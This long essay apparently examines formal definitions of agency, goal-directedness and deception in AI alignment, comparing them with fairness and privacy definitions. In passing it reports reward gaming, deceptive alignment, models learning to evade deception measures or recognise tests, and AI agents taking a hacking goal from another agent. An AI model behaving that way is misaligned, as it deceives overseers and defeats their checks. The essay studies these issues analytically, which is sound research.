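The test is still useful for checking safety arguments. An earlier paper proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender is therefore influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The earlier paper's diagram did not distinguish this design from one where the predictions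 come from another source.

Kenton and colleagues admit that whether a variable is labelled a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes. In their example, a blueprint determines how someone builds a thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct. If the researcher includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings makes it the goal.

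### Four ways agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence affects every part of agency. They start from a definition by the cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) quotes as "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms". They divide this definition into four conditions and argue that checking any of them first requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. Together, these choices form a reference frame.

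An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on how the person uses it. Researchers studying a neural network can likewise draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy may depend on which they choose.

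**Source of action.** An agent must cause its own actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings but a wall doesn't when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' method, and claim that whether it finds an agent can depend on which plausible set of variables is used. The thermometer example shows less than this, because all three versions contain an agent and disagree only about the labels. A researcher could make the agent disappear by leaving out everything the decision affects, but that seems more like an incomplete analysis than a rival point of view.

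**Goal.** Abel and colleagues note that any system with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always asks for 20°C could be described as having the goal of asking for 20°C, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as preferring simple ones.

**Adaptivity.** An agent's inputs must affect its outputs in the right way. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if changing its output is enough, but not if the policy itself must change.

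The thermostat shows how these choices combine:

| | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box on the wall | The box on the wall |
| Variables | Room temperature, switch, later temperature | The same, plus the engineers' choice of rule |
| Source of the action | The box, whose circuit moves the switch | The engineers, who fixed its responses in advance |
| Goals that count | Any goal that fits the behaviour | Only a goal that predicts better than "on when cold" |
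| What counts as adapting | Any change of output when the input changes | Only a change of rule |
| Verdict | Agent | Not an agent |

An example like this also fills a gap in the argument by Abel and colleagues, who reason that agency depends on a frame because each of its conditions does. A verdict on agency can stay the same even when every condition behind it varies. If every frame in which a rock adapts is also one in which something else causes its movements, the rock is never an agent. Similarly, an adult human may count as an agent in every frame that anybody would seriously propose. The argument shows that a verdict always involves a choice of frame, but showing that the choice matters requires two reasonable frames that give different verdicts on the same system.

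### Partial proofs and rival accounts

Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical" and leave the mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof, to future work. Nobody seems to have proved the whole claim since, but something close to a proof already existed for the part about goals.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) treats a system as anything that takes inputs and gives outputs. An observer attributes to the system a goal and a belief about its environment, and the attribution is acceptable if the system's behaviour would be the best way to reach that goal if that belief were correct. The paper proves that every system has at least one acceptable attribution. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is an acceptable attribution for which that behaviour is the only best choice.

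The thermostat illustrates the proof. Suppose it believes that once it does anything other than switch on when cold and off when warm, it can no longer succeed. Its actual behaviour is then the only rational one. The same argument works for a rock. It fails for a system that acts on coin flips, because always acting as if the coin had landed heads would do at least as well.

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for recognising agents by their behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give the full proofs and question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. The result is strong partly because the observer may attribute any belief, however false. They suspect that an attribution like the thermostat's would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent, but their framework doesn't yet provide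 a way to tell which attributions are better.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, find the same problem in causal models, where anything counts as an agent if its goal gives every outcome the same value. They exclude such cases by requiring an agent's behaviour to change in at least one situation when other mechanisms change. They also prove that if the parts of a system never change their rules in response to anything, describing them as one unit cannot turn them into an agent of this kind, which limits frame-dependence. The proof requires the combined description to predict the effects of interventions correctly and to keep all the information about the unit's inputs.

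Other researchers reject the idea that agency depends on an observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that judgments about agency then vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, and instead looks for laws specific to the agent that start its actions. *A Matter of Time* (2026) starts from biology and defines autonomy as a system's regeneration of the structures that keep it going. A living cell meets this definition, but a thermostat doesn't because someone else has to repair it. These accounts might make agency a fact about the system, but only for people who accept self-determination or self-repair as the right test. *A Matter of Time* also describes its account as "scale-explicit", so an observer still has to choose the scale.

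### Ranking frames by prediction

A natural reply to Abel and colleagues, in the spirit of Dennett, is that some frames predict better than others. They mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame but leave the question open.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned it into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by listing its responses to inputs, or as an agent, by naming its goal. If they consider the two kinds of description equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

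P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues say that a thermostat is on a "knife edge", because "if it's cold, heat" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. Their formulas show how easily the balance tips. Suppose an observer sees the thermostat switch on in five cold rooms and off in five warm ones. A device description has a separate unknown reliability for each response. If every degree of reliability is equally likely, the probability of five identical responses is 1/6, so the device description gives all ten observations a probability of D = 1/6 × 1/6 = 0.028. Under the goal of keeping the room near 20°C, the probability of ten correct choices out of ten is 1/11, or 0.091.

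G also depends on how many goals the observer considers. If the only alternative is making the room as warm as possible, G is about 0.046 and the thermostat is an agent with probability 62%. If the observer adds the goals of making it as cool as possible and burning as little fuel as possible, G falls to 0.023 and the probability to 45%.

More evidence doesn't settle the matter. After a hundred observations, half of them in cold rooms, the probability with four goals rises to 87%, but only because the device description requires estimating separate reliabilities for cold and warm rooms. With one reliability for the whole rule, the probability would be about a fifth, regardless of the number of observations.

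The ranking can be much clearer for complicated systems. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of the network is a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. But an observer with unlimited computing power could describe the network as a device by combining the goal with a program that works out the best moves. This description is longer than the agent description only by the fixed length of that program. Agent descriptions have a greater advantage only because observers have limited time and computing power, so the ranking partly depends on the observer.

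Jørgensen and colleagues tested an agent description by simulating five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the results with a baseline that always predicted the old levels:

| Voting system | Error, countries as agents | Baseline error |
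|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (designed to make honest voting pay) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The pattern makes sense, since a country ruled by a random citizen has no stable preferences. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent description was the best one. In the model, any set of pollution levels is the rational result of some set of national preferences, and a neural network found those preferences. A network that predicted pollution directly, without inferring national preferences, might have done just as well. Under the random system, it would have been hard to predict which citizen would win the draw, even with a good non-agent description.

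Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal workings are consistent with rational beliefs and goals. This tests more than outward behaviour, but the observer still has to propose the problem the system is supposed to be solving.

### The comparison with velocity

The phrase "reference frame" suggests a more reassuring reply, that agency may be relative without being arbitrary, as speed is. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 has a speed of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure to the other.

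*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly defends its definition of agency. The definition depends on the chosen scale and time horizon, among other things, but the paper compares systems only under matching choices and denies that this dependence makes agency "an arbitrary observer effect". This is a good rule for comparing two systems, but it doesn't help people who disagree about which choices to use.

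Changing a frame's boundaries or variables can sometimes be like changing the reference frame for a velocity, in that the answer changes but one answer can be derived from the other. In actor-critic training, one component learns to choose actions that a second component scores highly, and the second learns to predict rewards. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents here, neither of which aims directly at the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a simpler model with one reward-seeking agent correctly summarises the same system. The two models contain different numbers of agents, but the proof shows how one model follows from the other.

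The choice of what counts as a goal or as adapting differs from the choice of a reference frame in physics. Two physicists on different trains may measure different velocities for the same object, but they use the same definition of velocity and can convert one measurement into the other. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat adapts are using different definitions of adapting, and no conversion rule can settle which is right.

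This makes it hard to read frame-dependence as the alignment field's version of the fairness impossibility theorems. Both show that a formal approach has a limit, and McGregor and colleagues' theorem is a precise example. But the fairness theorems give the exact conditions under which their criteria conflict, and later work measured how much unfairness must remain. Abel and colleagues don't identify which systems get the same verdict in every frame, or what is lost by choosing one frame over another. Zadeh, an engineer whom they cite, had pointed out in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

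For goals and adaptivity, then, whoever chooses the frame decides much of the disputed question. Suppose a law restricted AI agents without defining them. A developer could argue that its model cannot adapt because its weights never change after release, and Kenton and colleagues' treatment of finished policies would give this some support. A critic could reply that the model changes its plans whenever a user tells it something new. Specifying the frame at least makes clear that they disagree about whether adapting during a task counts.

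Courts face a simpler version of this choice with velocity. The law measures a car's speed against the road, so a speeding driver cannot escape a fine by pointing out that the car was stationary relative to the lorry beside it. People accept that frame because it shows how fast the car is moving relative to pedestrians and lampposts. A law on AI agents would need a similar reason for choosing a frame, such as that it shows whether a system will work around people's attempts to stop it.

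## What the fairness record predicts for alignment, and where the comparison fails

The table below puts the four questions for a formal definition to the main definitions in both fields.

| Definition | New result | Confusion cleared up | Prediction checked | Satisfying it and missing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair testing, 1966–76 | The criteria conflict unless the test is perfect or performance is unrelated to group | Errors of prediction and shares admitted | None | Use a test that barely predicts one group's grades (Cleary's criterion) |
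| Calibration and error-rate balance | They conflict when base rates differ | The judge's question and the defendant's | The trade-off appeared in four data sets, as algebra requires | Discard information about some of one group (calibration) |
| Causal definitions of fairness | Most lead to policies that every stakeholder would reject | Race affecting decisions, and decisions affecting racial gaps | None | Admit students by lottery |
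| Calibration for illness | Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score | Cost and illness | Better data cut the unexplained illness by 84% | Enrol the sickest when others would benefit more |
| Equal false positive shares (Amsterdam) | Both the model and the caseworkers were biased | Little | Equality in testing did not last in the pilot | Balance nationalities and overlook parents |
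| Impact ratio | Gaps in single jobs that pooled figures hid | Little | None | Pool jobs whose gaps cancel |
| Deception in causal games | A check that kept artificial players honest | Honest influence and deception | Only in two small games | Call a car safe without ever checking it |
| Contradicted belief (MASK) | Larger models were more accurate and less honest | Honesty and accuracy | No clear link to success in a deception game | Write a lie for a fictional character |
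| Belief misalignment | A fundraiser can mislead with few false statements | False statements and misleading effects | Matched human ratings (correlation 0.79) | Make an honest mistake |
| MEG | A goal for next week shows up as a goal for tomorrow | Strength of purpose and size of reward | None outside the setting measured | Always turn left |
| Causal test of agency | A recommender had reason to change its users' opinions | A finished policy and the process that trained it | None | Share a goal with someone and count as one agent |

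Most of these definitions produced something new and cleared up a confusion, but they did much worse at prediction. The health-care study and belief misalignment each have one clear predictive success, and Amsterdam has one clear failure.

If alignment goes the way fairness did, four things should happen, and each of them could turn out false.

### Limits before a winning definition

Alignment researchers should prove what formal definitions cannot do before they agree on one. Darlington showed in 1971 that the fairness criteria conflict, and none has become generally accepted in the 55 years since.

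Researchers have already proved several limits in alignment. McGregor's group proved that every system's behaviour fits some goal and belief, and Bellot's group proved that knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what the agent will do. In 2022 Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues proved a limit on preventing reward gaming, in which a system scores better on a stand-in for its designers' true goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A stand-in is safe if no change of policy can raise the score on it while lowering the score on the true goal. They proved that if policies can involve chance and the true goal doesn't give every policy the same score, a stand-in is safe only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does.

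For example, suppose people want a robot to clean the kitchen and the living room, but its reward counts only the time it spends on the kitchen. A clean kitchen is part of what they want, but the reward can rise while the robot does less of the cleaning they want. If the robot goes from spending 30% of its time on the kitchen and 60% on the living room to spending 40% on the kitchen and none on the living room, its reward rises from 0.3 to 0.4, while the share of its time spent on either room falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

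No definition has become standard. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work to be done.

The prediction would fail if, within about five years, most researchers settled on one definition of deception, goal-directedness or agency and used it to compare systems. It is a safe prediction, though, because getting a whole field to adopt a definition takes longer than proving a limit, which two people can do in a few months.

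### One word for several measurements

Researchers already define "agency" in several ways. According to *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026), current definitions require an agent to be unpredictable and to have a will. Orseau and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a system looks like an agent when a short description of its goal predicts what it does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) requires an agent to have intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness.

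*Math for AI safety* suggests tracking agency by time horizon until someone defines it. A system's time horizon is the highest task difficulty at which it succeeds about half the time. Difficulty is usually measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizon is easy to check, but it measures competence rather than agency. A model that finishes a day's programming on request has a long time horizon whether or not it has aims of its own.

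A single paper can contain two measures that disagree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades the complexity of an agent's goals from 0, for no goal, to 5, for an agent that can generate new goals without limit. It also suggests measuring complexity by the length of the shortest description of a goal and of what would count as achieving it. But levels 1 and 2 of the scale both describe an agent with a single goal, and differ in how complicated its actions are. "Win at Go" is a short description of a goal that takes very complicated play to achieve, so a Go program would score higher on the scale than on description length.

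The stakes are higher with deception because the label affects whom people blame. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) separates deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, from goal drift, which it notes people might see as an honest mistake.

Other sciences have had this trouble for decades. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals to organisms. *Dirty concepts in AI alignment discourses and some guesses* discusses Gomez-Lavin's complaint that cognitive scientists practise "philosophical laundering" when they build loaded ideas such as agency and volition into the technical term "working memory". Treating a long time horizon as proof of agency would be a similar mistake.

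Scoring the same models on several measures that share a name could test the prediction. If the rankings agreed closely, the differences between formulas would hardly matter. The evidence on deception so far suggests that the rankings disagree, but it covers only two models. GLM-4.7-Flash scored worse than Qwen on one benchmark and slightly better on MASK.

### Companies will report the measure that suits them

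The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The closest case is xAI, which had a model do badly on MASK and later reported an internal test on which a newer model scored best. But xAI also published the bad MASK result, which a company determined to hide its failures would not have done.

This prediction is easier to check for AI companies than for New York's employers, because outsiders could not see the audits that employers left unpublished. Model cards are public, and outsiders can run a benchmark that a company has stopped reporting on any model it has released. The prediction holds if companies drop tests on which their models did badly more often than tests on which they did well, and fails if they keep reporting the same outside tests through bad results. Nobody seems to have counted how often each happens.

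A company can also have a good reason to drop a test, for example that every model now passes it. The count would therefore need to account for how well rival models did on each test at the time.

### A definition lasts when a decision depends on it

Cleary's definition survived partly because it fitted a decision colleges were already making. The four-fifths rule has lasted since 1978 because an enforcement agency can use it to decide when to ask an employer for an explanation. Few people would say the rule captures what fairness means, so a definition can last without being correct.

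Some alignment researchers have also concluded that definitions should start from their uses. *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* retracts the same researcher's earlier proposal to start from philosophical intuitions about goals and test the result against arguments about AI risk afterwards. It starts instead from the uses, one of which is the argument that most goals give a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. A useful definition should then make high goal-directedness a necessary condition for such behaviour. This requirement is much stricter than sounding plausible, because a system that scored low and still resisted shutdown would refute the definition.

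*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also uses its definitions to inform a decision. The dangers it describes require all three of its properties, so developers could avoid those dangers by removing any one. The paper focuses on limiting the means to act and eliminating goal-directedness. It treats a model trained only to imitate human text as not goal-directed, and says goal-directedness arises later in training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and reward it for answers people like.

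xAI's MASK limit is a counterexample, or at least a warning, because the company released a model that broke it. A written rule apparently isn't enough if the organisation that wrote it can make exceptions. The prediction would fail outright if a measure that nobody uses to decide anything, as MEG is now, became a lasting standard among researchers.

### Where the comparison fails

Fairness criteria conflict mathematically, so more evidence about the defendants cannot resolve the conflict. Definitions of deception, by contrast, depend on facts that nobody has recorded, such as what the speaker believed. For example, calling Gemini's claim to be Qwen a lie assumes that the prompt did not change Gemini's belief about which model it is, and Gemini's answers cannot confirm that.

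A reliable way to read beliefs from a model's activations would settle some disputes about deception, whereas no measurement could have settled the dispute over COMPAS, which was about which fairness metric to use. Until such a method exists, a developer can choose a convenient assumption about what a model believes, which is harder to detect than the choice of a convenient metric. Fairness research also has unobserved quantities, such as crimes the police never discovered, so the difference is one of degree.

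Fairness is also a value, while goal-directedness is at least partly a matter of prediction. People can agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much a college should value diversity. If they disagree about whether a model is trying to reach the goal square, they can put a useless key in the grid and see what the model does. Deception falls somewhere between, because people may know exactly what a seller knew, wanted and said, and still dispute whether keeping quiet about the garage was deceptive. Agency also becomes a question of value once a law attaches duties to it.

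Alignment researchers also have an advantage, because they can run the same model a thousand times and change one detail each time, while a court cannot rerun a defendant's release. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that qualities such as compassion are standing dispositions, which depend on what an agent would do across many circumstances and not on one set of decisions. Honesty is surely the same. What a person would have done in other circumstances is mostly guesswork, but researchers can test much of what a model would do, provided that it doesn't recognise the test.

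Testing a model on its own can still miss goals it would get from elsewhere. In July 2026, according to *Math for AI safety*, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They got the goal from another AI agent, not from a human.

The last difference makes the fairness record too optimistic a guide to alignment. Developers did train models to meet fairness criteria, and Amsterdam's reweighted model shows that the results can carry over badly to new cases. But a capable language model, unlike a welfare model, might work out what its auditors are looking for, and training it against a measure of deception could teach it to deceive in ways the measure doesn't detect. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* raises a similar worry, that better detection may lead to more sophisticated deception. Abdulhai and colleagues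 reduced belief misalignment through training, and part of that drop could come from the model learning to deceive in ways their measure misses.

### A definition of privacy that won

Privacy is a useful second precedent because its researchers also face opponents who look for gaps. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, identified the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data with the names removed by matching birth date, sex and postcode against a voter list. In response, Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati developed k-anonymity, which requires each combination of such details in a published table to match at least k people.

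k-anonymity was easy to understand, but it failed to keep diagnoses private. If k is 5 and the five men in their forties from one district all have HIV, anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of those men learns his diagnosis. Two tables can also reveal a diagnosis together, even if each has k = 5. If a patient visits two hospitals and HIV is the only diagnosis that appears in the patient's group in both tables, anyone who knows about both visits and can identify the groups can infer that the patient has HIV. Researchers added conditions on the variety of diagnoses in each group, but others found gaps in those conditions too.

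In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy. It puts a condition on the procedure that produces the published figures, where k-anonymity puts one on the figures themselves. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

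The number ε sets how much one person's data can change the chances of any result. A smaller ε means more privacy.

A survey about tax evasion can satisfy the definition by using coin flips. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader answers "yes" with probability 0.75 and anyone else with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. If an official thought there was a 10% chance that you evaded tax, your "yes" would raise this to 25%. The survey can still estimate how common evasion is, because if a share p of people evade tax, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5p.

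Differential privacy prevailed because it had advantages that k-anonymity lacked. Its bound on privacy loss holds against every attacker, whatever they already know, and no later analysis of the results can weaken it. Two publications with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, which covers the case of the two hospitals. Programmers could also build differential privacy into software.

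Differential privacy also won by giving up an older ideal, that published data should reveal nothing about a person that an outsider couldn't have learned without the data. Dwork proved that useful data cannot meet this ideal. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part. Differential privacy limits only the added risk from taking part. The limit theorem came with the winning definition and explained why it had to be narrower, so such theorems are poor evidence that no definition will ever win.

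Google and Apple have used differential privacy to collect statistics from people's devices, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Fairness researchers would recognize the disputes since then. The definition does not fix ε, and the bureau chose a total of 19.61 for the data used to draw electoral districts. The formal bound is then a factor of e^19.61, or over 300 million, which rules out almost nothing, although the practical protection may be much better. Demographers objected that the added noise distorted figures for small places, and Alabama sued. Anyone applying the definition must also decide whether to protect one answer or everything about a person. Someone whose insurer raises premiums for all smokers may feel that the definition does not cover their complaint.

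Differential privacy is strong because the designer controls the randomness its guarantee depends on, such as the coin flips in a randomized survey. Alignment definitions mostly lack this advantage, since developers don't control what a language model believes. The closest parallel may be MacDermott and colleagues' proof that a system scores 0 on their measure of goal-directedness for any goal its decisions cannot affect. Like the privacy bound, this result holds whatever the system does. It suggests seeking guarantees about what a system can influence, which are easier to design for than guarantees about its goals.

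### Whether there is a right definition to find

Some alignment researchers hope for definitions as strong as this for the central concepts. *Why Agent Foundations?* (John Wentworth, 2022) starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a stand-in for something valuable stops being a good one once people optimise for it. In a story about a Soviet factory, planners who rewarded the number of nails got tiny nails, and planners who rewarded weight got lumps of steel. Wentworth calls a formula that remains a good stand-in even when people optimise for it the "true name" of a concept.

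If a secure device leaks a radio signal, its designers could make sure that the signal has no correlation with the data inside, but an eavesdropper might still learn something about the data. For example, if the data X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leaked signal is X², the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who receives 0 knows that X is 0. Mutual information is the average of log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] over the pairs of values of the data and the signal. It is zero only if the data and the signal are independent, in which case no eavesdropper can learn anything about the data from the signal.

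A reader objected that nobody could ever confirm a value of exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. Suppose a measure is always within 0.1 of the true value. It understates the best option by at most 0.1 and overstates the chosen one by at most 0.1, so the chosen option is at most 0.2 worse than the best. This is correct, but the bound holds only if the measure is always that accurate. Amsterdam's criterion was close enough in the test data but not in the pilot.

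Wentworth accepts that people can succeed without a true name. One-time pads, a kind of unbreakable code, seemed secure long before anyone could prove it, and markets produced decent nails without anyone having a theory of markets. The worry is that misaligned systems may look fine at first, so researchers who rely on luck won't know when they have failed. Wentworth's "acid test" for a definition is to show, by both experiment and proof, that systems satisfying it have the other properties people expect of the concept. *Agent foundations* says such work is neither really mathematics, whose theorems need not reflect anything in the world, nor really science.

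Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, looked for a true name for manipulation and guessed that none exists, or at least none that would help with alignment. Good counsel is hard to separate from manipulation because both change what a person wants.

Byrnes thinks the ordinary distinction depends on a mistaken picture of free will as a cause with no causes of its own. We feel that Ahmed has been manipulated when his action traces back to Bob's will instead of his own. But Ahmed's desires always have causes, and the better an AI can model them, the less sense the distinction makes to it. Byrnes goes through the obvious repairs:

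- Penalising an AI for changing people's values, compared with what they would have been if it did nothing, also discourages it from telling them true and useful things.
- Another proposal counts a system as an agent if an observer can predict its ends but not its means. A person brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then pursues them cleverly, still counts.
- An AI could give information without caring what people conclude from it. Byrnes thinks such an AI would be bad at explaining anything difficult, because a good teacher keeps trying until the pupil understands.

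The argument is strong for manipulation and weaker for deception. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, we can describe the wrong as a false belief that Bob caused for his own purposes, without a theory of free will. We have no similar description for cases where Bob changes Ahmed's desires by choosing which true facts to tell him.

Wentworth answered in a comment that a general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into parts. If the process working on one part could take over the others for its own ends, the system would fail, so a working intelligence must have some way to keep its parts from manipulating each other. There may be one natural way to do this. Byrnes doubted that human minds have such separate parts, because a person looking at one patch of a painting still interprets it in the context of the whole. Wentworth replied that people often do get absorbed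 in a subgoal and forget what it was for.

Wentworth admits that this argument doesn't describe the notion it points to. Also, a rule that keeps the parts of one mind from interfering with each other might not carry over to an AI and a person who want different things, because those parts ultimately serve the same goal.

A third position, common among philosophers and held by some alignment researchers, is that nobody should expect a formal definition of agency, any more than of tables or democracy. On this view, researchers should treat agency as a cluster of traits and identify which ones make a system dangerous. The privacy case suggests that this view and Wentworth's are more compatible than they look. Privacy is still a cluster with no generally accepted definition, but one part of it, the added risk from being in a data set, has a definition that has held up against determined opponents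 for twenty years.

None of the definitions of goal-directedness has passed Wentworth's acid test yet. For MEG to pass, someone would have to choose a goal based on a system's behaviour in some environments, show that the score predicts its behaviour in others, and then prove that high-scoring systems have a property people worry about, such as resisting shutdown.
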